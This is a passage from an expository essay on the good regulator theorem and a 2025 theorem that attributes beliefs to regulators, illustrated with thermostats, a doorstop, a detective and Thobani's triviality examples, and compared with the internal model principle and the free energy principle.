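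A simple animal shows how this happens. Suppose that food arrives every third day, and the animal fills its store with enough for three days. On each day without food it uses up one day's supply, and it dies if the store becomes empty. Let x be the number of days' supply in the store and y the number of days until the next meal, where y = 1 means that food arrives at the next step. The good set contains every state in which the animal is alive. It survives exactly when y is no greater than x, so the largest regulating set gives these beliefs:

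| Supply in the store | Attributed belief about the next meal |
|---|---|
| 3 days | in 1, 2 or 3 days |
| 2 days | in 1 or 2 days |
| 1 day | in 1 day |
| none (dead) | absurd: no possibility remains |

The updates are consistent. If the animal has two days' supply and no food arrives, the only remaining possibility is a meal in one day, which is the belief that goes with one day's supply. After a meal, the animal could work out that the next one is three days away, but it forgets this and considers all three possibilities. If it has one day's supply and no food arrives, it has observed something its belief ruled out, and it dies.

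The theorem attributes the most definite and most hopeful belief to the hungriest animal, which must find food soon to survive. The belief is that food is about to arrive. The animal may have no evidence for this, so a belief that the theorem attributes to an agent may be a condition for the agent's success rather than something the agent has learned.

A smaller regulating set gives a more natural interpretation. If the animal starts just after a meal, the system cycles through (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 1). In each of these states the supply equals the number of days until the next meal, so the store works as an accurate timer.

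### Earlier work on physical systems as reasoners

Virgo and colleagues trace the core idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1960 work on filtering, which means estimating a changing hidden quantity from a series of measurements. In 2021 Virgo, Biehl and McGregor turned it into a general question about physical systems. They asked when an observer can treat the states of a machine, which change as it receives inputs, as probability distributions over something hidden. Their answer was a consistency condition. If the observer converts the machine's state into a distribution and updates it by Bayes' theorem, the result must match the distribution the observer would get by letting the machine change state and then converting the new state.

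One example in the paper is a counter that goes up by one for each head in a series of coin tosses and down by one for each tail. An observer can interpret it as choosing between two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time or 25 per cent. If the two are equally likely when the counter is at zero, a count of k means odds of 3ᵏ to 1 in favour of the 75 per cent hypothesis, because by Bayes' theorem each head multiplies the odds by three and each tail divides them by three.

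Another machine counts heads and tails separately. The observer can subtract one count from the other and use the same two hypotheses, so three heads and one tail give a 90 per cent probability that the coin mostly lands heads. Or the observer can interpret the two counts as a distribution over every possible bias. If all biases were equally likely at the start, the expected chance of heads after the same four flips is two thirds. Both interpretations are consistent, and examining the machine's workings could not show which is correct.

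Exact Bayesian updating is a demanding condition for noisy machines. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor proved that if a finite machine can move from any state to any other whatever the input, its only consistent interpretations give every state the same belief. The old belief and the input determine the posterior, so all the states that could come next must share it.

Biehl and Virgo extended this approach to action. In their definition, the attributed beliefs must follow Bayes' theorem, and the machine's action in each state must be the best one given the belief attributed to that state. They showed that such machines exist with an example based on a problem from Edward Sondik, which has two hidden states, two actions and two sensor values. The machine's state is a number from 0 to 1, which the observer interprets as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine takes action 1 if this number is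 below about 0.119 and action 2 otherwise. If the number is 0 and the sensor value is 1, for example, the machine moves to 0.25, which is the Bayesian posterior.

The 2025 theorem relaxes both requirements. Beliefs can lose information, and an action only has to keep the agent within its goal according to its belief.

Other work in this line attributes beliefs and goals to a system based on its behaviour alone. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) combine an imagined environment with a success signal that the agent may be unable to observe. An observer may attribute this environment and goal to a system if its behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success. Dennett, whose intentional stance inspired the work, thought we should treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. McGregor and colleagues test only whether the attribution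 fits the behaviour, and they acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank the many attributions that fit.

An agent's attributed beliefs update as if it has not yet succeeded, even when it probably has. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first step but can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it failed, action B would bring the first. A second success adds nothing, so the agent should choose B, and its beliefs update as if the first step failed. McGregor and colleagues also show that ordinary Bayesian updating works if every success after the first is removed from the imagined environment.

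The rule can fail for agents with limited memory. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a counterexample based on the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. In a simple version, he has to take the second of two identical exits. He takes the first if he always turns off and misses both if he never does, so his best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. For the policy in their example, there is no way to attribute beliefs that update by the rule.

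The free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, similarly describes many physical systems as if they were inferring the causes of their sensory inputs, and some versions include a map from internal states to beliefs about the outside world. But it derives the model from the actual environment's dynamics, whereas Biehl and Virgo allow the model to be wrong. Virgo and colleagues say their theorem grew partly out of an attempt to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 version of the principle. They don't know whether the theorem and the principle are related in a precise way.

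### From control-theory models to beliefs

Earlier in 2025, Baltieri and colleagues proved that a model in the sense of the internal model principle also gives rise to beliefs. They reversed the map from the system's states to the controller's, so that the belief for each controller state is the set of all system states that map to it.

For example, suppose a controller has setting A in spring and autumn and setting B in summer and winter. The map from seasons to settings is a homomorphism, because each season determines the next and the settings alternate. The reversed map takes A to the belief that it is spring or autumn, and B to the belief that it is summer or winter.

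Observations never alter these beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues attribute to the controller only an approximate model of how the seasons change, in which summer or winter can follow spring, because both go with setting B. In spring, the controller's next belief is therefore {summer, winter} whatever signal it receives, even one that it is spring, from which a person who knew the order of the seasons would conclude that summer comes next. This fits a controller that follows its own rule and ignores its inputs. The beliefs also never overlap, since each season goes with only one setting.

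The later theorem can treat this controller as knowing the true order of the seasons, with forgetting replacing the approximation. After the signal, the updated belief contains only summer, and the controller then forgets enough that its belief becomes {summer, winter}. The theorem also covers agents whose observations matter, such as the thermostat with the six-state set. The thermostat's next belief depends on the sensor reading, and its two beliefs overlap at 20 and 21 degrees.

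### Limits of the theorem

Like the definition of a good regulator, the theorem applies only to deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. The beliefs it attributes to a regulator contain no probabilities, so a state that occurs once in a million steps counts as no less possible than one that occurs every other step. Adding probabilities would probably require more than a regulating set, because the set shows which temperatures can occur while the heater is on but not how often.

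The theorem guarantees an interpretation in which the model is the environment itself, but the observer can use another. For example, if the room contains a clock that affects nothing, the guaranteed model includes the clock, but a simpler model without it might be more useful.

The observer can also attribute a model that is wrong. Suppose the toy thermostat's heater breaks, so the room cools by one degree at every step. The thermostat is still a subjective good regulator relative to a model in which the heater works, with the beliefs ψ(on) = {20} and ψ(off) = {21}. When the heater is switched on, those beliefs allow only a reading of 21, but the real sensor shows 19, then 18, then 17. The consistency condition does not apply to readings that the beliefs rule out, so the thermostat still counts as believing that the room is at 20 degrees as the room keeps cooling.

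The theorem also applies to environments the agent has never encountered. If a thermostat would keep a certain greenhouse within range, an observer can interpret the thermostat as having a model of that greenhouse, even if it is still in its box.

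## When the attributed model is trivial

The belief theorem applies even to an agent that never senses anything or changes. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open when people want it open. It has only one state, which we can call ∗, one action and one possible sensor value. Its environment can still be complicated. Suppose that the door can be open or shut, and that the wind blows at every other step. The two states in which the door is open are good. With the doorstop in place an open door stays open, so these two states form a regulating set, and the observer attributes the belief

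ψ(∗) = {open and windy, open and calm}.

At each step, "open and windy" becomes "open and calm" and vice versa, so the updated belief is the same set as before, as it is for any one-state agent. Such an agent's combined states (∗, y) differ only in y, so R is in effect a set of environment states, and ψ(∗) is all of R. The consistency condition then requires only that the environment never leaves R, which is forward-closure again. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial because the belief doesn't depend on the agent's state in any interesting way. The interpretation can still be very detailed. For example, if the environment included the city around the building, the doorstop would have a belief about the city.

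They contrast the doorstop with a detective who follows clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. A small version shows the difference. Suppose that Anna, Ben or Carl committed a crime, and that only the innocent have alibis. The detective first checks Anna's alibi and accuses her if it fails. If it holds, he checks Ben's, and then accuses Ben if it fails and Carl if it holds. The good set contains every state in which he is not accusing an innocent person. The largest regulating set gives these beliefs:

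| What the detective is doing | Attributed belief about who is guilty |
|---|---|
| Checking Anna's alibi | Anna, Ben or Carl |
| Checking Ben's alibi | Ben or Carl |
| Accusing Anna | Anna |
| Accusing Ben | Ben |
| Accusing Carl | Carl |

The second belief leaves out Anna because, if she were guilty, Ben's alibi would hold and the detective would wrongly accuse Carl. The beliefs match what a competent detective would know at each stage. A detective who stayed in his office and accused nobody would also be a good regulator for this good set, but his belief would always be "Anna, Ben or Carl".

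Virgo and colleagues say that the detective is highly "intertwined" with his environment, meaning that he succeeds through feedback between his state and the world's. They don't define the word precisely, but it has to mean more than that an agent's belief depends on its state, because that is also true of the timer that switches a heater on and off at alternate steps. In a room without draughts, the timer and the toy thermostat have the same belief map because they have the same largest regulating set. Yet the timer's beliefs change on a fixed schedule, while the thermostat's depend on its readings. An observer therefore has to look at an agent's update function as well as its belief map to find out whether its beliefs follow the evidence.

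### Thobani's triviality argument

Thobani had objected to trivial models in *Synthese* in 2024, in a criticism of Conant and Ashby's theorem and the internal model principle. A triviality argument attacks a definition by showing that it covers cases it plainly should not. Anyone who accepts the argument can look for a better definition, give up the concept, or concede that it applies far more widely than people had thought. Thobani wants a better definition of "internal model".

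His example against the 1970 theorem is a golfer's putter on sloping ground. The system's event S is the position of the hole, and the regulator's action R is the angle of the putter, from 60 to 120 degrees. The ground slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole at any of these putter angles. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is therefore an optimal regulator with no randomness, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's position. Under the theorem, the putter counts as a model of the hole's position, although its angle does not depend on where the hole is.

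The internal model principle excludes this case, because a constant controller can't copy a changing exosystem. Thobani's example against the principle is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, and its state is its height and the change in height before the next step. Each change is half the previous one until a change is smaller than 0.1, after which the ground is level. For example, the height might rise by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, then stay the same. The controller is the spring, and its state is its length and the change in its length. The system is on target when the ground is level.

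Thobani assumes that each state of the ground produces a different state of the spring. The spring then changes by a definite rule that mirrors the ground's, and it satisfies the assumptions of Wonham's version of the principle. (A real spring would not behave quite like this, since on level ground it carries the same weight at any height. But a small wheel that rode up and down beneath a fixed rail would serve the argument as well.)

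He gives two reasons for denying that the spring is a model. First, the ground simply pushes on the spring, which doesn't use the resemblance to predict the ground or to set its own length. Second, the spring can't run without the ground, so someone who measured the spring could work out the current height but not predict later heights.

A defender might therefore also require that the exosystem not affect the controller while regulation is succeeding. Thobani replies that researchers who cite the principle would then have to check that their own cases meet this requirement, and that a rock on a beach would still meet it. The waves alternate between high and low. The wave that strikes at time 0 throws the rock up the beach if it is high and drags it down to the seabed if it is low, and no later wave moves the rock. The rock is radioactive, and its pattern of emissions is different at every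 moment, so it contains a clock.

The rock's state at any time consists of its clock reading and its location. Thobani sorts these states into two groups:

- "high" contains the beach at even times and the seabed at odd times;
- "low" contains the beach at odd times and the seabed at even times.

The rock moves from one group to the other at every step, exactly in time with the waves, so it meets the criteria for an internal model even though the waves no longer affect it. The clock comes from an older debate about computation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) responds to Hilary Putnam's claim that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton. Chalmers argued that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of what it means to implement a computation.

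Nothing uses the rock's resemblance to the waves. Thobani adds that a person could hardly use it, because the clock never repeats a state, so the list of states in each group is infinitely long. That claim seems too strong for his own example, since anyone who could read the time from the radiation would only need to know whether it was even or odd. But that person would already have to know that the waves alternate, and would learn only the time and the height of the first wave from the rock.

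Thobani concludes that mappings between systems are easy to find. He proposes that something is a genuine model only if an agent can use its variables as predictions about the target, in a way that helps explain the agent's success at a task. Models are then one kind of representation. He also considers whether a model must be able to run offline, without input from its target. He regards complete independence as a strong demand and thinks a lesser degree might be enough.

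### The same examples under the belief theorem

Thobani's examples pass the 2025 test as easily as they pass the older ones. We can define the putter's good states as those in which the ball is in the hole or rolling towards it, and the spring's as those in which the ground is level. The rock has nothing to regulate, so we can count every state as good. The table shows the beliefs that two different regulating sets give in each case.

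| Agent | Belief from the largest regulating set | Belief from a smaller regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| Putter | the ball is in the hole or on its way, wherever the hole is | at 63 degrees, the hole is on the left; at 90 degrees, it is on the right |
| Spring | the ground is level at some height | the ground is level at the height that matches the spring's length |
| Rock | the wave is high or low | the wave is high in the "high" group and low in the "low" group |

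With the largest set, all three models are trivial. This set gives each agent state x the belief containing every environment state from which the system would stay good if the agent started in x. The belief is the same for every x exactly when the agent's starting state doesn't affect whether the system stays good. The putter's angle, the spring's length and the rock's location don't affect this, but the thermostat's setting does. A room at 22 degrees stays in range if the heater is off but not if it is on.

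The smaller sets show how easily an observer can attribute something more impressive. The putter's angle and the hole's position never change, so the observer can pair any angle with any position and still have a forward-closed set. The observer could also reverse the rock's beliefs, so that it expects a low wave whenever the wave is high. These beliefs are just as consistent, since the rock and the waves both keep alternating. They are always false, but the definition of a regulating set doesn't require the system ever to be in that set.

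Using the largest set would therefore be a reasonable first test for triviality, but the timer passes it, so the test doesn't identify the models Thobani cares about. The toy thermostat also meets part of his standard, because its setting guides its success. But the observer, not the thermostat, predicts the next reading, by applying the update rule to the attributed belief. The detective comes much closer to the standard, since he uses what he has learned to decide whom to investigate next and could go on reasoning at home.

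In their 2025 theorem, Virgo and colleagues accept Thobani's conclusion more than they rebut it. They replaced the 1970 definition of a model, as he recommends, but conceded that their own definition applies very widely. They also agree with him on the practical point. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designers of regulators must begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues deny that anything similar follows from their theorem, since a carpenter, for example, can make a good doorstop without a model of doors.

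The concession seems unavoidable, because a doorstop regulates successfully without a model in Thobani's sense, so "every good regulator has a model" can be true only if some models are trivial. A theorem about genuine models would have to cover fewer regulators. Thobani hopes for one that specifies which tasks require an agent to have such a model. Richens and colleagues take a step in this direction with their theorem about agents that can pursue many goals, but it shows only that someone else could extract a model from the agent's policy.

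### Does the theorem say more than its definitions?

The maps ψ and φ are the sets R and G rewritten, so one might suspect that the theorem only restates its definitions. A reader of the online article *the internal model principle a straightforward explanation* made a similar complaint about the internal model principle, that it seemed to assume its conclusion. The reply was that this was roughly right, but that Wonham and others claim the assumptions naturally hold when a real controller is doing its job. That defence is less useful here. Whether a real controller is autonomous on target is a substantial question, but the 2025 theorem assumes only that the agent has a regulating set.

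A better defence is that the theorem rules out most of the beliefs an observer might attribute. The toy thermostat has two settings and four good temperatures. Each setting could go with any of the 16 subsets of those temperatures, which makes 256 belief maps that imply success. Only ten are consistent. One of these is empty for both settings, and the other nine correspond to the nine regulating sets. Some of the excluded maps sound sensible. For example, an observer might say that the thermostat always believes the room is somewhere from 19 to 22 degrees. This is inconsistent, because a room at 22 with the heater on warms to 23. Finding the nine maps requires facts about how the thermostat and the room behave, and an observer who attributes any other map has made a mistake.

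Regulation has very little to do with whether an agent has consistent beliefs. The lemma behind the theorem applies to every forward-closed set, whether or not its states are good. An observer can always say that an agent considers everything possible, and even definite beliefs can be consistent when the agent fails. The reversed thermostat, which heats warm rooms and lets cold ones cool, has the consistent beliefs "21 degrees or more" when its heater is on and "20 degrees or less" when it is off. After the first step these beliefs are always true, while the temperature moves ever further out of range. A good regulator differs only in having some consistent beliefs that imply success, which is another way of saying that R ⊆ G.

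McGregor and colleagues found something similar in their framework, in which an agent tries to make at least one success as likely as possible. They proved that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. For instance, any behaviour is optimal for a goal that is bound to succeed whatever the agent does, as with the putter.

The case against is stronger if "has a model" is supposed to be a discovery about the agent. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) suggests that the hypothesis is warranted if it leads to new, testable predictions. On this view, the governor of a steam engine is at most a model for an outside observer, whereas a brain that uses a model to predict its sensory inputs has one. The belief map ψ fails this test because every prediction an observer can derive from it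 already follows from R. The theorem translates between two descriptions of the same behaviour and shows exactly which statements about belief are legitimate translations. This is useful to anyone who already wants to describe an agent in terms of beliefs, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside a regulator.

### The observer's three choices

Virgo and colleagues say that an observer has to choose what to treat as the agent and where it ends, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. In their mathematics, these choices determine the division into X and Y, the good set G, and the regulating set R.

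The choices of agent, goal and R can each change whether the attributed model is trivial. If the agent is the doorstop alone, it has one belief. If the agent is the doorstop and the caretaker who moves it, it has many states, and its beliefs might concern whether a delivery is due. Ashby had already written that the line between organism and environment becomes "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary", in a passage that *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) quotes. A detective whose only goal is to avoid accusing the innocent can succeed with an unchanging belief, but one who must also name the culprit by the third day can't. The choice of R determines whether the putter has any belief about where the hole is.

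Virgo and colleagues answer the worry that these beliefs are mere fiction by arguing that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system, an idea they take from a 1991 paper by Dennett. In the toy thermostat, an experimenter could check whether a set is forward-closed by starting the system in each of the set's states and watching one step. Observers may disagree about which of the nine consistent, non-trivial belief maps to use, but preferring some other non-trivial map wouldn't make it consistent. This shows that attributions of belief can be wrong, though not that one of the nine is the thermostat's real belief.

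Virgo and colleagues also suggest how one might try to eliminate the observer:

- Study every possible division into agent and environment, every possible goal and every valid way of achieving it. They think that category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, would suit this task.
- Score the choices numerically, so that some count as better than others. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Orseau and colleagues did something like this in 2018 by calculating the probability that "agent" describes a system better than "device" does. They tested their method only in small grid worlds.
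- Use biology to treat some choices as more fundamental, for example by counting a state as good if the organism still exists in it.

None of these would completely remove the observer's role. A complete catalogue would list all nine of the thermostat's belief maps without selecting one. Scoring the maps would single one out, but somebody has to choose the scoring rule. Biology may settle an organism's goal, but an observer must still choose which regulating set to use and sometimes where to draw the organism's boundary. Using the largest regulating set requires no further choice once the boundary and goal are fixed, though that set may include states the system will never be in.

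### Simulated creatures, enactivism and the free energy principle

Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's simulated agents, which seemed to refute Conant and Ashby, lie somewhere between the doorstop and the detective, according to Virgo and colleagues. They respond to their surroundings to some extent, but also rely on how their bodies and environments behave anyway. In one simple design, a light sensor on each side of a vehicle drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the vehicle turns towards the light. When the right wheel turns faster, an observer might attribute to the vehicle the belief that the light is on the left. That belief would disappear as soon as the wheels turned at equal speed, since the vehicle has no memory other than its wheel speeds. The theorem thus accommodates such agents by allowing them very slight models, but it provides no measure of how trivial a model is.

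Enactive cognitive science holds that meaning arises from an organism's need to maintain itself, and many of its supporters distrust talk of internal models. Virgo and colleagues think their own models might be acceptable to enactivists, because these models come out of the dynamics of agent and environment rather than being proposed as mechanisms to explain the behaviour. The beliefs attributed to a self-maintaining animal are about what its surroundings must be like for it to survive, which resembles an enactivist account of meaning.

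Thobani cites a 2020 paper by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston that interprets the 1970 theorem to mean that a controller's dynamics, including its actions, amount to a model of its environment. He warns that this notion of a model may be too weak. Many people value internal models because an animal could use one to consider an action without performing it, which is hard to do if the model consists partly of the animal's actions.

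The belief map ψ also resembles the "synchronisation map" in some versions of the free energy principle. That map takes a system's average internal state to the average external state, given the state of the boundary through which inside and outside interact. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) states that the map exists only if boundary states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. For example, many patterns of light on the retina can produce the same signal in the visual cortex, and the map exists only if all of these patterns imply the same average scene. Virgo and colleagues don't need this condition, because ψ can include every scene that is possible, but the resulting beliefs may be very vague.

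The free energy principle was meant to show the stronger result that certain physical systems must appear to perform Bayesian inference. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found technical problems at several points in one argument for this. The problems don't affect theories that start by assuming that an agent minimises free energy. The 2025 theorem avoids the problems by using a much weaker standard for what counts as a belief, so it can't be used to repair the argument for the stronger result.

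### The slogan in 2026

Researchers still cite the 1970 theorem for more than Conant and Ashby proved. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues that computation alone can't produce consciousness, responds in a footnote to people who use the theorem to support machine consciousness. They reason that a system that regulates its environment well must contain a model, and that containing a model is enough for some form of experience. The paper rejects the second step but "grants entirely" the first, describing the theorem as showing that regulation requires internal models.

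The concession is a mistake, and the paper could have rejected both steps. The theorem shows only that the actions of the simplest optimal regulators are a function of the system's events, and that function may be constant. The concession also fits poorly with the paper's main argument, that a computational description of a physical system depends on an observer's choice of how to map one onto the other. Under the 2025 account, a thermostat's model of a room depends on an observer in the same way.
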